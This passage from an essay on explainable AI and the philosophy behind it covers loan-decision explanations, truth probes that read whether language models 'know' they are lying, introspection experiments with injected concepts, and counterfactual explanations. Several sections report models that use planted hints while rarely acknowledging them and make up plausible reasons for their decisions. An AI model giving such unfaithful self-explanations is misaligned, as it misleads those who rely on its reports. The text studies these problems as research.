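An explanation can match a network at every step and still be useless to the person who receives it. Speith and colleagues, like Páez, tie understanding to what people can do. They group these abilities into six clusters: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining them, and designing such a system. Which ability matters depends on the person. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to be able to assess the decision, while a developer needs to be able to intervene.

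A user test for the loan network could combine predicting and intervening. The lender randomly divides 150 loan officers into three groups and shows them all the same 20 past applications with the network's decisions. One group also gets explanations from the tool being tested, another gets explanations that look the same but describe a different network, and the third gets none.

The lender then takes the explanations away and asks everyone to predict the network's decisions on 40 new applications, half of which it approved. If it had refused 32 of them, an officer could score 80% by always answering "refused". With an even split, someone who guesses will get about 20 right, and has only about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more. Half of the new applications change a single fact in one the officers have already seen, so a general sense of who makes a good borrower won't be enough.

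For the second part, engineers have planted a fault that makes the network penalise anyone who moved house in the past year. The officers choose which of ten facts the network should stop using. They also rate their own understanding, and the lender compares these ratings with their test scores but does not count them towards the scores.

The group given explanations of the wrong network is the most important part of the design, because people may do better simply from having something to read and spending longer on each case. If that group does as well as the one given real explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping.

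Several of these features follow advice from Speith and colleagues. They concede that people might repeat an explanation without understanding it or predict correctly by luck, so they recommend asking people to restate the explanation in different words or make predictions about many altered cases. They would exclude self-reports, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't.

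Krishnan objects that such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what interpretability is. Someone might understand the network perfectly and be unable to put it into words. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a version of the concept of understanding that serves research on explainable AI, not a definition of its nature. They compare their criteria to those of conceptual engineering, in which the revised concept should resemble the old one and be fruitful. This seems a fair answer for a lender choosing software, though it would be a poor one for a philosopher of mind.

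The account's contribution to testing is less clear. As evidence that abilities are measurable, Speith and colleagues cite experiments in which participants predicted a model's classifications (2011), worked out which values in a decision tree would have to change to alter its answer (2014), and chose between equally accurate classifiers with the help of LIME (2016). So researchers were running ability tests up to thirteen years before the account appeared. The account connects each kind of test to the people who need that ability, which should help a lender avoid testing prediction when its applicants need to contest decisions.

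### Ruling out the rival explanation

Officers can do well on their test even if they believe a wrong explanation. Suppose many people in one postcode moved there recently for work, so that a short time in the job and a bad postcode usually go together. Officers who wrongly think the network decides by time in the job will still predict most of its decisions. To expose the mistake, the lender has to include people living in other postcodes who have new jobs, because the two explanations imply different decisions for them.

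Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, generalise this idea. They hold that an explanation is testable only if someone can state the conditions under which they would reject it, and only if it is precise enough to allow this. A good test also has to separate it from its rivals. To say how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E, they use a formula by the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

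explanatory power = [P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)]

The result ranges from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence, to 1, when H perfectly explains the evidence. It is 0 when the evidence is irrelevant to H.

One of their cases comes from medical imaging. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and mapped the areas that mattered most to its decisions. The maps suggested that it had learned to find cancerous cells, but it might only have been finding bright pixels. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and they start out equally likely. A researcher could re-examine the images to see whether the highlighted areas look like tumour. If the chance of a match is 95% when the network finds cancer and 90% when it finds brightness, a match raises the probability of the cancer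 hypothesis only from 50% to 51%, and its explanatory power is about 0.21. If the researcher instead chemically stains the tissue itself, and the chances of a match are 95% and 5%, a match raises the probability to 95%, and the explanatory power is 0.9.

Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the maps with stained tissue, and the results agreed with the cancer hypothesis. The probabilities here are made up for illustration, and in practice researchers would have to guess them. Still, the formula shows why a new experiment on the sample provides much more evidence than looking at the picture again.

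The staining test explains what the network responds to. Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in explanations of the world behind the data, and their best example comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognise compounds that act on two biological targets instead of one. They then used Shapley values, which score a feature by how much the prediction changes when it is left out of various combinations of features. In several compounds, the highest-scoring atoms together formed caffeine, suggesting that caffeine causes the double action in some compounds. A literature search then found a 2008 study of different molecules in which caffeine derivatives did act on both targets.

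I think this test is weaker than Boge and Mosig suggest. If the search had found nothing, that might only have meant that nobody had looked. The data also contained a few single-target compounds with caffeine, and the models misclassified almost all of them. Those errors are good evidence that the models relied on caffeine, but the compounds themselves count against the simplest causal claim, that caffeine is enough to make a compound act on more than one target. Boge and Mosig also describe a better test, which is to collect varied compounds with and without caffeine and compare how they act.

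### Complaints that such tests are missing

Watson (2022) writes in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that researchers agree explanations must be faithful, but often fail to say whether they mean faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data. Suppose the lender's files record each applicant's total pay for the year and any one-off bonus included in it. Only steady pay predicts repayment, so a good model subtracts the bonus from the total. The size of the bonus doesn't predict repayment by itself, but raising it on the form without changing the total lowers the score. A method that lists the bonus as important is therefore faithful to the model but misleading about borrowers.

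*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises popular methods for systematically giving importance to inputs that are independent of the outcome the model predicts. This is an error if the explanation is meant to tell a scientist why people default, but the refused applicant may well want to know that her bonus counted against her. Two sound benchmarks could therefore give the same method opposite marks if they were designed for different purposes.

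Watson also complains that the vast majority of methods come with no error rates. LIME varies an applicant's file at random, so it can give different answers on different runs. If 20 runs put debt first 11 times and income first 9 times, a letter that reports one run as the reason leaves out that the other factor came first almost as often. Without error rates, Watson argues, nobody can subject an explanation to a severe test, roughly one it would probably fail if it were false. Finally, he complains that researchers treat an explanation as a finished product, when successful explanation usually involves questions and replies. The officers' test has this fault too, since nobody in it may ask the tool anything.

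Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that researchers advertise methods with benchmarks that only seem relevant.

A survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gives a clearer idea of how common these faults are. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 11% formally defined what explanations should achieve. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with three. At that error rate, the 77% figure is still reliable enough, but the 11% figures could be far off.

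Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Only four had run user studies. Yet 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately. The researchers are rightly cautious about this last figure, because satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

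They conclude that the field should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They ask researchers to define their goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use and evaluate the method with people in that setting. They consider the objection that theory in machine learning usually comes after methods that work, as it did with deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers could see progress because predictions got better, whereas explainability research has no such signal. That reply is strong, and it makes measurement more urgent than definition, because researchers with a rough definition and a good test could at least discover that their methods were failing.

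### When the measure becomes the target

A published score changes what people build. One common test of faithfulness blanks out the facts an explanation lists as important and measures how much the output changes. But a network may treat a blank income as zero, and an applicant with a large mortgage and no income may be unlike anyone in its training data. Developers who tune a method to this score could end up with one that picks whichever facts most distort the network's output when they are missing. The score would rise while the explanations got worse, an example of Goodhart's law.

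Researchers can also test an explanation by scrambling the network's weights and checking that the explanation changes, or by retraining the network without the supposedly important facts. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that these tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. They complain that researchers optimise such scores without checking that the scores matter to anyone, which produces metrics that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless".

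They propose treating each automatic score as a hypothesis. The lender could apply both the blanking test and the officers' test to the same ten explanation tools. If the same tools do well on both, the automatic score can stand in for the officers' test. I think this result holds only for tools that nobody had tuned to the automatic score. Once developers start tuning tools to it, the lender has to run the officers' test again.

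However, optimizing for a measure is sometimes legitimate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness as a distance between two lists of numbers, which training can reduce. Engineers could write the explanation first, then train a network to match it at each layer. If the network still judged borrowers well, the lender would have a network that works as the explanation says. This would refute the limit claim if the definition also supplied an explanation worth matching, but the engineers would have to find that explanation themselves.

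### What conceptual engineering requires here, and who does it

To be useful in machine learning, a revised concept has to be computable as well as clearer and more fruitful. It also has to be exact enough that two engineers who read it would write the same program. They then need a benchmark, a shared set of cases with known answers.

None of the proposals has all of this. Explanatory faithfulness is stated in formal notation, but it applies only to explanations that imply some activity at each layer, which a letter in plain English doesn't do. The officers' test gives an exact score, but it requires 150 people to spend an afternoon on it. Boge and Mosig's formula is quick to calculate, but only once someone has supplied the probabilities. The easiest source of cases with known answers is hand-built networks like the income checker, but a method that works on a network with two units may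 not work on one with two billion.

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement doesn't have to be purely mathematical when human judgment is involved, as long as it specifies what someone is explaining and to whom.

The people behind these proposals do not divide neatly into philosophers who set goals and engineers who meet them. Ayonrinde works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Jaburi is an independent researcher, yet their paper is the most philosophical of the group. They take their account of what it means for a network to represent something from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Speith and colleagues are mostly philosophers, with one psychologist. Boge is a philosopher and Mosig a bioinformatician, and the testing framework they recommend came from researchers in medical imaging. The 2026 call for foundations has ten authors, who work at companies such as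 Google and Bosch and at universities such as Harvard and Duke, and none lists a philosophy department.

Computer scientists can define the goals of explainability, as Bohlender and Köhl did, but the 2026 survey suggests that they mostly don't. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves suggest looking to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for help in defining an explanation. This supports a modest version of the value claim. Philosophers are useful here partly because they will spend time on a question that conferences have not rewarded. If reviewers began to demand definitions and user studies, as Moshkovitz and colleagues would like, computer scientists would have a reason to do more of this work themselves.

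## Philosophical criticism and experiments on belief and introspection

Philosophers and machine learning researchers have been debating in print whether a language model has beliefs that researchers can read from its internal activity, and whether the model can report on that activity itself. Williams and colleagues cite both debates in their case for philosophy. Readers can use the papers' dates and citations to check who proposed what first.

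### Reading truth from a model's activity

Suppose the lender replaces its loan network with a language model that reads applications and writes the replies. One reply gives an applicant's debt as the reason for refusing her a loan. The lender wants to know whether the model treats that sentence as true.

The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried to build such a check in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and companies, fed them to a language model and recorded the activity at one layer. They trained a probe to tell from this activity whether a statement was true. To make sure the probe had not just learned facts about particular topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

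Their method needs statements that people have already labelled. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues did without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to give the statements scores p and q between 0 and 1 that made this quantity small:

[p − (1 − q)]² + (the smaller of p and q)²

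The first part is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second part penalizes a probe that scores everything 0.5. It is 0.01 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both scores are 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the formula does not indicate which answer is true. It only requires the probe to find something that one statement has and its opposite lacks.

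### The trouble with "not"

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann retested the two methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They added "not" to some of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France will reject the statement that Paris is not in France, so a probe that detects belief should work on both. The probes trained on ordinary statements did much worse on the negated ones. Perhaps they had partly learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which helps predict whether an ordinary statement is true but is misleading when the statement is negated.

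Their objection to Burns and colleagues was more conceptual. Many properties belong to a statement but not to its opposite, such as being true, being what most people think, or being stated in an encyclopedia. A probe that found any of these would score very well on the formula, and more data of the same kind would not show which one it had found.

Levinstein and Herrmann regard it as an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs. Some critics say that models can't have any, because training rewards them only for predicting words. The two philosophers reply that keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict words, and that natural selection produced animals with beliefs even though it rewards only reproduction. However, a belief has to guide what its holder does. A tree's rings contain its age, but the tree doesn't use that information, and a probe alone cannot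 rule out that a model's activity also contains information about truth that the model doesn't use.

### New datasets and a change to the activity

Three months later, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In the abstract, they call research on such probes controversial and mention the probes' failure to generalise "in basic ways". They wrote new sets of simple, unambiguous statements. One set has 1,496 statements about which country a city is in, and another has the same statements with "not" added. Others cover translations from Spanish and comparisons between numbers.

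The negated statements also helped separate truth from likelihood. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its words often occur together, so it is a more likely piece of text than the true statement "Paris is not in Japan." A probe that had only learned which text is likely would get these backwards. Marks and Tegmark found that in sufficiently large models, probes trained on one set of statements often worked on quite different sets, particularly if the training included both statements and their opposites.

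They then tested whether the models use what the probes find. They gave a model a few statements labelled true or false, followed by a new one for the model to label. While the model processed a false statement, they pushed its activity in the direction that the probe associated with truth. The effect is

(lean after the push − lean for false statements) / (lean for true statements − lean for false statements)

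where "lean" is the probability of the answer "true" minus that of "false". Say that a model's lean is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and that the push moves it from −0.6 to 0.3. The effect is then 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, which is three quarters of the way to treating the false statement as true. Marks and Tegmark found substantial effects in both directions. The best results came from the simplest probe, which just takes the average activity for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones.

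In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why probes can fail on statements containing "not". They found that activity varies along two directions, one for truth and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Suppose ordinary true statements have the values (1, 1) and ordinary false ones (−1, −1), while negated true statements have (1, −1) and negated false ones (−1, 1). A probe trained on ordinary statements can add the two numbers to get 2 for true and −2 for false. But the sum is 0 for every negated statement, so the probe can't tell which are true. A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four kinds correctly. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this finding and reported 94% accuracy on factual statements.

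### What would make it a belief

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out when activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

Each condition needs its own experiment. Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If a probe can detect from the model's internal activity that the subject is plural, the activity carries that information. If researchers erase the information and the model starts choosing the wrong verb, the model was using it. If they replace "plural" with "singular" and the model writes "is", they have produced a misrepresentation, because the model now behaves as though there were only one key. This last experiment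 is more informative than erasing, because random damage to a network can also make its grammar worse but is unlikely to produce the exact error the researchers predicted.

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has four criteria for belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy requires a test on facts the model could be expected to know, which Azaria and Mitchell had already run. Coherence requires the test to include logically related statements too. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" should give about 0.1 to its negation, and shouldn't give a higher score to "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" than to either half. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so a probe trained on cities should also work on, say, employers. Testing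 use requires an intervention like Marks and Tegmark's.

Accuracy is an awkward criterion for a belief detector because beliefs can be false. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect detector would score that statement as true, and a researcher checking it against an atlas would mark the detector wrong. Accuracy is therefore a good test only on easy questions. On hard ones, how the model uses a belief is better evidence. The lender could check whether the model acts on the mistake, for instance by giving Sydney's postcode when asked for one in the capital. Anyone who builds Chalmers's log of a system's beliefs will need such a test, since the log is supposed to record the system's errors too.

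### Accurate reports and privileged access

Reading a model's activity with probes is laborious, and asking the model would be much easier. In a 2023 paper, *Introspective Capabilities in Large Language Models*, the philosopher Robert Long argued that nothing about language models rules out introspection. He proposed training them to predict their own internal states.

A correct answer would not settle whether the model had introspected. Suppose the lender's model correctly says that it refused an applicant because of her debt. Another model might have guessed the same from her file. Philosophers traditionally hold that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning that they can find out what they think in a way nobody else can. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) deliberately do not require such access for introspection.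 On their "lightweight" definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. One of their examples is a model that infers from its own writing how random its word choices were set to be.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and colleagues including the linguist Kyle Mahowald objected that the model has no special access to the setting, because anyone can read the same text and draw the same conclusion.

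An earlier experiment tried to measure this difference. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues, including Long, trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of its answer to a question without first answering the question. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it predict what the first model would do. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

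The gap suggests that Llama had information beyond what its behaviour provided. But an identical twin might also predict someone better than a stranger could, without seeing inside their head. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) makes this kind of objection. A model predicting itself has the same training as its target, while a different model does not, so the comparison is between two types of model rather than between one with inside access and one without.

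Other evidence suggested that models lack privileged access to their own internal states. Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall results on privileged access as mixed.

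### Injecting a thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. He planted a concept in a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed. To obtain the pattern for a concept, researchers record the activity when a model reads about it and subtract the activity for neutral text. They then add a multiple of the result while the model is doing something else:

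new activity = old activity + strength × pattern

Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In one case, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. To check whether injection simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also injected concepts while asking questions whose answer is plainly no, and found no such tendency.

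Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 821 concepts on two large public models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, to find out how the models detected the injection. They compare it to finding out that you are drunk. You can infer it from the room spinning, or you can simply feel drunk. Similarly, a model with "volcano" injected might expect everyone to be talking about volcanoes. The ordinary prompt would then be unexpected, and the model could infer that someone had tampered with it.

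To separate the two, they showed the model a transcript in which a researcher says all this to a different, fictional model, and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. The injection still went into the model that was answering. If that model was only reacting to a strange prompt, it should report an injection in the fictional model about as often as in itself. Neither Qwen nor Llama ever claimed to detect an injection when there was none. When there was one, both sometimes attributed it to the fictional model, so inference explains part of the result, but they attributed it to themselves more often. For Qwen the gap reached 51 percentage points when the injection came about a quarter of the way through the network, while for Llama it was 15 points at most.

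Lederman and Mahowald tested whether the models were merely more cautious about others than about themselves by mentioning the concept in the prompt without injecting it. If the models were more cautious about others and judged by how strange the prompt looked, an odd prompt should have led them to make more false claims about themselves than about the other model. Instead, they made some false claims about the other model and none about themselves.

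The models were much worse at identifying the injected thought. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on where the injection was. If the researchers stopped injecting before the answer began, Qwen detected the injection nearly as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Apparently it detected an anomaly and then guessed the concept. The right word often appeared only because the continuing injection made it more likely.

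The first version of the paper concluded that the models have direct access to their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in this, and later papers cite the work under the title *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The third-person version included a transcript that made the prompt much longer. When they gave the model an equally long transcript, presented as a conversation with the model itself, the detection rate fell about as low as in the third-person version. So prompt length, rather than whose thought it was, seems to explain much of the gap. In a short version about another model, claims of detection rose a lot but were often still less frequent than in the first-person version. That leaves some support for direct access, though the result is sensitive to details of wording.

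The results also call for caution because the researchers counted only coherent answers, which strong injections often prevent, and used another language model to grade them. When they asked Qwen under injection whether Donald Trump was putting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered yes in up to 16% of cases at some settings. It detected 30% to 60% of real injections, so a general tendency to agree with strange claims can explain some of the detections but probably not most.

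### When a model explains itself

A model that can detect an injection without knowing its content could warn the lender that someone has interfered with the model, but a refused applicant needs to know which fact counted against her. If the model can report only that something unusual happened in its processing, any reason it adds is a guess. "Your debt" would then be much like the answer "apple" for an injected thought, a guess that comes readily but is often wrong.

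Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often explain their own behaviour by making up a plausible cause. Something similar happens in models' written reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models examples in which the correct answer always came first, and the models followed this pattern in their own answers. In other experiments, researchers planted hints, which the models used but acknowledged only in a minority of cases.

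An explanation can be accurate without privileged access, though. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as apartments or loans using randomly chosen weights for their features, without stating those weights. The models could then report roughly how much each feature had counted, and further training made the reports more accurate. An outsider could have worked out the same weights by watching enough decisions, but this hardly matters to the applicant if the report is right.

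Privileged access matters more to the lender, which has to decide how far to trust reports it has not checked. If a model can only describe itself from the evidence everyone else has, the lender gains nothing by asking that model instead of another one, and any evidence that misleads outsiders will probably mislead the model too. The lender should then treat the model's letter as one more hypothesis about the decision, and test it by changing the applicant's debt in the file to see whether the decision changes.

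### Did the criticism change the experiments?

The papers on belief support a modest claim that philosophical criticism influenced experiments. Marks and Tegmark mention the failures in their abstract and test negated statements. Bürger and colleagues open with the same failure and set out to explain it, so their paper would probably have been different without the retest. More recent work on lie detection, including *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), also cites Levinstein and Herrmann, but a citation does not show whether their work changed an experiment.

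The philosophical part of the criticism has a weaker claim to credit. Experimenters were already intervening on networks' activity to see whether the networks used it, as the team that studied Othello had done in 2022. In June 2023, shortly before Levinstein and Herrmann's paper appeared, Kenneth Li and colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention*. They shifted a model's activity in directions associated with truth, which raised its share of truthful answers on one test from 32.5% to 65.1%. Marks and Tegmark therefore did not need a philosopher to suggest intervening. Herrmann and Levinstein published their four criteria after Marks and Tegmark had measured accuracy, tested negations, moved probes between topics and intervened. The criteria should help the next team by organising good practice that already existed.

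Experimenters would probably have found the other flaws too. By the end of 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proved that a probe for arbitrary features can satisfy Burns and colleagues' formula, and had shown probes picking up irrelevant words they had added to the text. Levinstein and Herrmann had made much the same point about five months earlier, which is a useful head start in a fast-moving field.

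In work on introspection, it is harder to separate the critics from the experimenters. Long made a proposal and then helped run an experiment. Lindsey discusses the objection by Song, Lederman and colleagues and connects it to his own requirement that a report should depend on internal processes. He calls Binder and colleagues' definition too weak for similar reasons. He would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states and call predictions of one's own behaviour "self-modelling". The objection appeared two months before his paper, so it may have influenced his terms, but he is discussing definitions in that passage and does not say there that the objection shaped the experiment.

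Experimental work also influenced philosophers. Lederman and Mahowald say that two earlier studies inspired theirs: Lindsey's experiment and Song, Hu and Mahowald's study of grammar, which used a third-person comparison and had no philosopher among its authors. The philosophers' contribution is clearer in the hypotheses. Some philosophers think that we learn what we believe by inference from facts about the world, and others that we have a kind of inner sense. These theories suggested two mechanisms that a model might use, and the experiment was designed to distinguish them. But the theories did not predict that a long prompt would produce much of the effect. Only further experiments revealed this.

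Within months, three technical papers cited Lederman and Mahowald's results: *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote; *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026); and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also cites a post on the forum LessWrong that raises a worry closely related to Lederman's. The post argues that tests of introspection must rule out "causal bypassing", in which whatever produced the internal state also produces the correct report by a separate route.

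### Counting citations and asking scientists

Two exchanges that philosophers chose as their best examples cannot show how often philosophy influences science. The most recent large count measures the influence of science on philosophy. Michael Prinzing, a researcher at Wake Forest University, used a language model to examine the citations in 38,442 articles from 21 philosophy journals between 1970 and 2024. As Daily Nous reported in *Philosophy: More Empirical Than Ever*, fewer than 10% of the articles cited any empirical source in the early 1970s, and over 50% did by the 2020s. Philosophers are therefore much less likely than before to theorise without data, which partly answers the complaint that they work from the armchair, but this is not evidence that scientists read philosophy.

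*We are Who We Cite* (2023) counted citations by papers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. These papers cited machine learning about as often as all subjects outside computer science combined. A large share of the citations outside computer science went to linguistics, mathematics, psychology and social science. The study does not single out philosophy, but it predates the experiments on introspection described above.

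Pradeu and colleagues distinguish between publishing in scientific journals, being cited there, and producing something that scientists recognise as a result. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, so a count based only on where philosophers publish would miss it, even though experimenters cite it and one group explained the failure it reported. *The visibility of philosophy of science in the sciences, 1980-2018* instead maps which disciplines cite philosophers of science.

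The University of Waterloo's *Moving Beyond Anecdotes* describes a survey with more positive results. Over 2,000 scientists and engineers, including computer scientists, responded from 54 universities in Canada and the United States. Most thought that philosophy of science had a positive influence on their field, and about half had collaborated with a philosopher of science, according to the university's *New paper published by CoLab members* (2026). The share who had collaborated is surprisingly high. The researchers drew their sample at random, but people who had worked with a philosopher may have been more willing to answer questions about philosophy.

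Philosophers think that conversation matters more than publication. *Pathways of Influence*, an interview study of 35 philosophers of science, found that meeting scientists face to face was one of the most effective ways to have an impact, if not the most effective. Lederman and Mahowald work at the same university, and they thank both Lindsey and Levinstein for helpful discussions. Citation counts would not show whether a remark in one of those discussions changed an experiment.

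## Explanation methods derived from philosophical definitions

Philosophers can influence research more directly than through citations or conversation if engineers turn one of their definitions into an algorithm. The argument for the limit claim assumes that stating what counts as success doesn't tell engineers how to achieve it. If that is right, a definition probably won't get them very far. Researchers have built several explanation methods around definitions of explanation or causation, and we can test the assumption by looking at how much they had to add to those definitions.

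### The nearest world in which she gets the loan

David Lewis, who posed the puzzle about Karl's beliefs, also wrote a well-known theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. One example is the claim that the lender would have approved the refused applicant if her debt had been 10. Roughly, Lewis held in 1973 that this claim is true if the lender approves her in the nearest possible world where her debt is 10. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is nearer the more closely it resembles the actual world.

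In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), a legal scholar, a data ethicist and a computer scientist, used this idea to define a kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation tells a person which facts about her would have had to be different for the decision to be different, ideally with as little change as possible. Lewis starts from a change in the facts and asks what would follow, whereas Wachter and colleagues start from the decision the person wants and look for the nearest world in which she gets it.

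A computer can run this search if the "world" is just the applicant's file. The program looks for the altered file x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between the two files. The weight λ sets how much reaching y′ matters compared with staying close to the real file. The program raises λ until the altered file's score is close enough to y′.

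With the original loan formula, the applicant's income of 40 and debt of 20 give her a score of 0.4, and she needs 1. Distance here is the total change in thousands. If λ is 10, the program changes nothing, because any change would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. If λ is 100, it lowers her debt to about 11.4, which gives a score of 0.92. If λ is 1,000, it lowers her debt to about 10.1, which gives 0.99. As λ grows, the debt approaches 10, the answer you get by solving the formula by hand. The program works the same way for a network, where nobody can work out the answer by hand.

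This search works like training, except that it adjusts the file instead of the weights. Wachter and colleagues used a standard training algorithm and found that any algorithm capable of training the model seemed to work equally well. So once they had written the definition as a formula, they could use existing algorithms to find explanations that satisfied it. The lender can also give such explanations without revealing, or even knowing, how the network works.

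### Which world is nearest

An income of 55 would also have brought the applicant's score to exactly 1, but the program returned the lower debt because a change of 10 is smaller than a change of 15. Suppose, though, that incomes typically vary by 30 between applicants and debts by only 5. If the program divides each change by the typical variation, the change in income is 15/30 = 0.5 and the change in debt is 10/5 = 2, so it returns the higher income instead.

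If the program instead squares each change in thousands before adding them up, two moderate changes can total less than one large one. The nearest approved file then has an income of about 44.6 and a debt of about 13.1. All three answers are true, but each implies different advice for her.

Lewis's definition does not specify how to measure the distance between worlds, and Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated this without reaching a consensus. They suggest dividing the change in each variable by the typical distance from that variable's median in the data, which a few extreme values would hardly affect. They also prefer adding up the sizes of the changes rather than their squares, because this tends to leave most variables unchanged and so gives people a shorter explanation. These are good statistical reasons, but they cannot be derived from the idea of a nearest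 world.

The choice of distance measure makes a large difference. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, squared distance unadjusted for the spread of each variable gave a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The grade scale normally stops at about 4. When they adjusted for spread, the result was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

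The program also produced fractional and negative values for race, until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data. After that, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network treated black students worse. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

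They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one. The refused applicant might be unable to change her income but able to pay off a debt. This is sensible, but it makes the single nearest world, the part of the definition most like Lewis's, less important in the finished method than in the motivation for it.

### What the method took from philosophy

Watson says that Wachter and colleagues explicitly motivate their method with Lewis's theory of causation. They use Lewis's phrase "closest possible world" throughout, but they take at least as much from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition. If the network would not have classified the applicant as a bad risk without her debt of 20, then the debt explains the classification.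 Such an explanation covers only what the network "believes", so the lender can give it without knowing what causes people to default.

They also say their way of altering facts is closer to Judea Pearl's than to Lewis's. Pearl, a computer scientist, represents an intervention by setting one variable and leaving the others unchanged unless they depend on it.

Researchers had already used this kind of search to fool image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it, and Wachter and colleagues describe one such method as a counterfactual by a different name. In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost had also looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content. Engineers would therefore probably have had the algorithm without Lewis, but they might have lacked a reason to offer its output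 to a refused applicant as an explanation.

The philosophical vocabulary also helped with a problem that people trying to fool classifiers did not need to solve. The smallest change that turns a network's "cat" into "dog" is often too faint to see, and the altered picture is apparently unlike any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues take this as a reminder that the nearest world must also be a possible one. They conclude that researchers must learn more about what makes an image realistic before they can rely on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

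### Enough for a refusal

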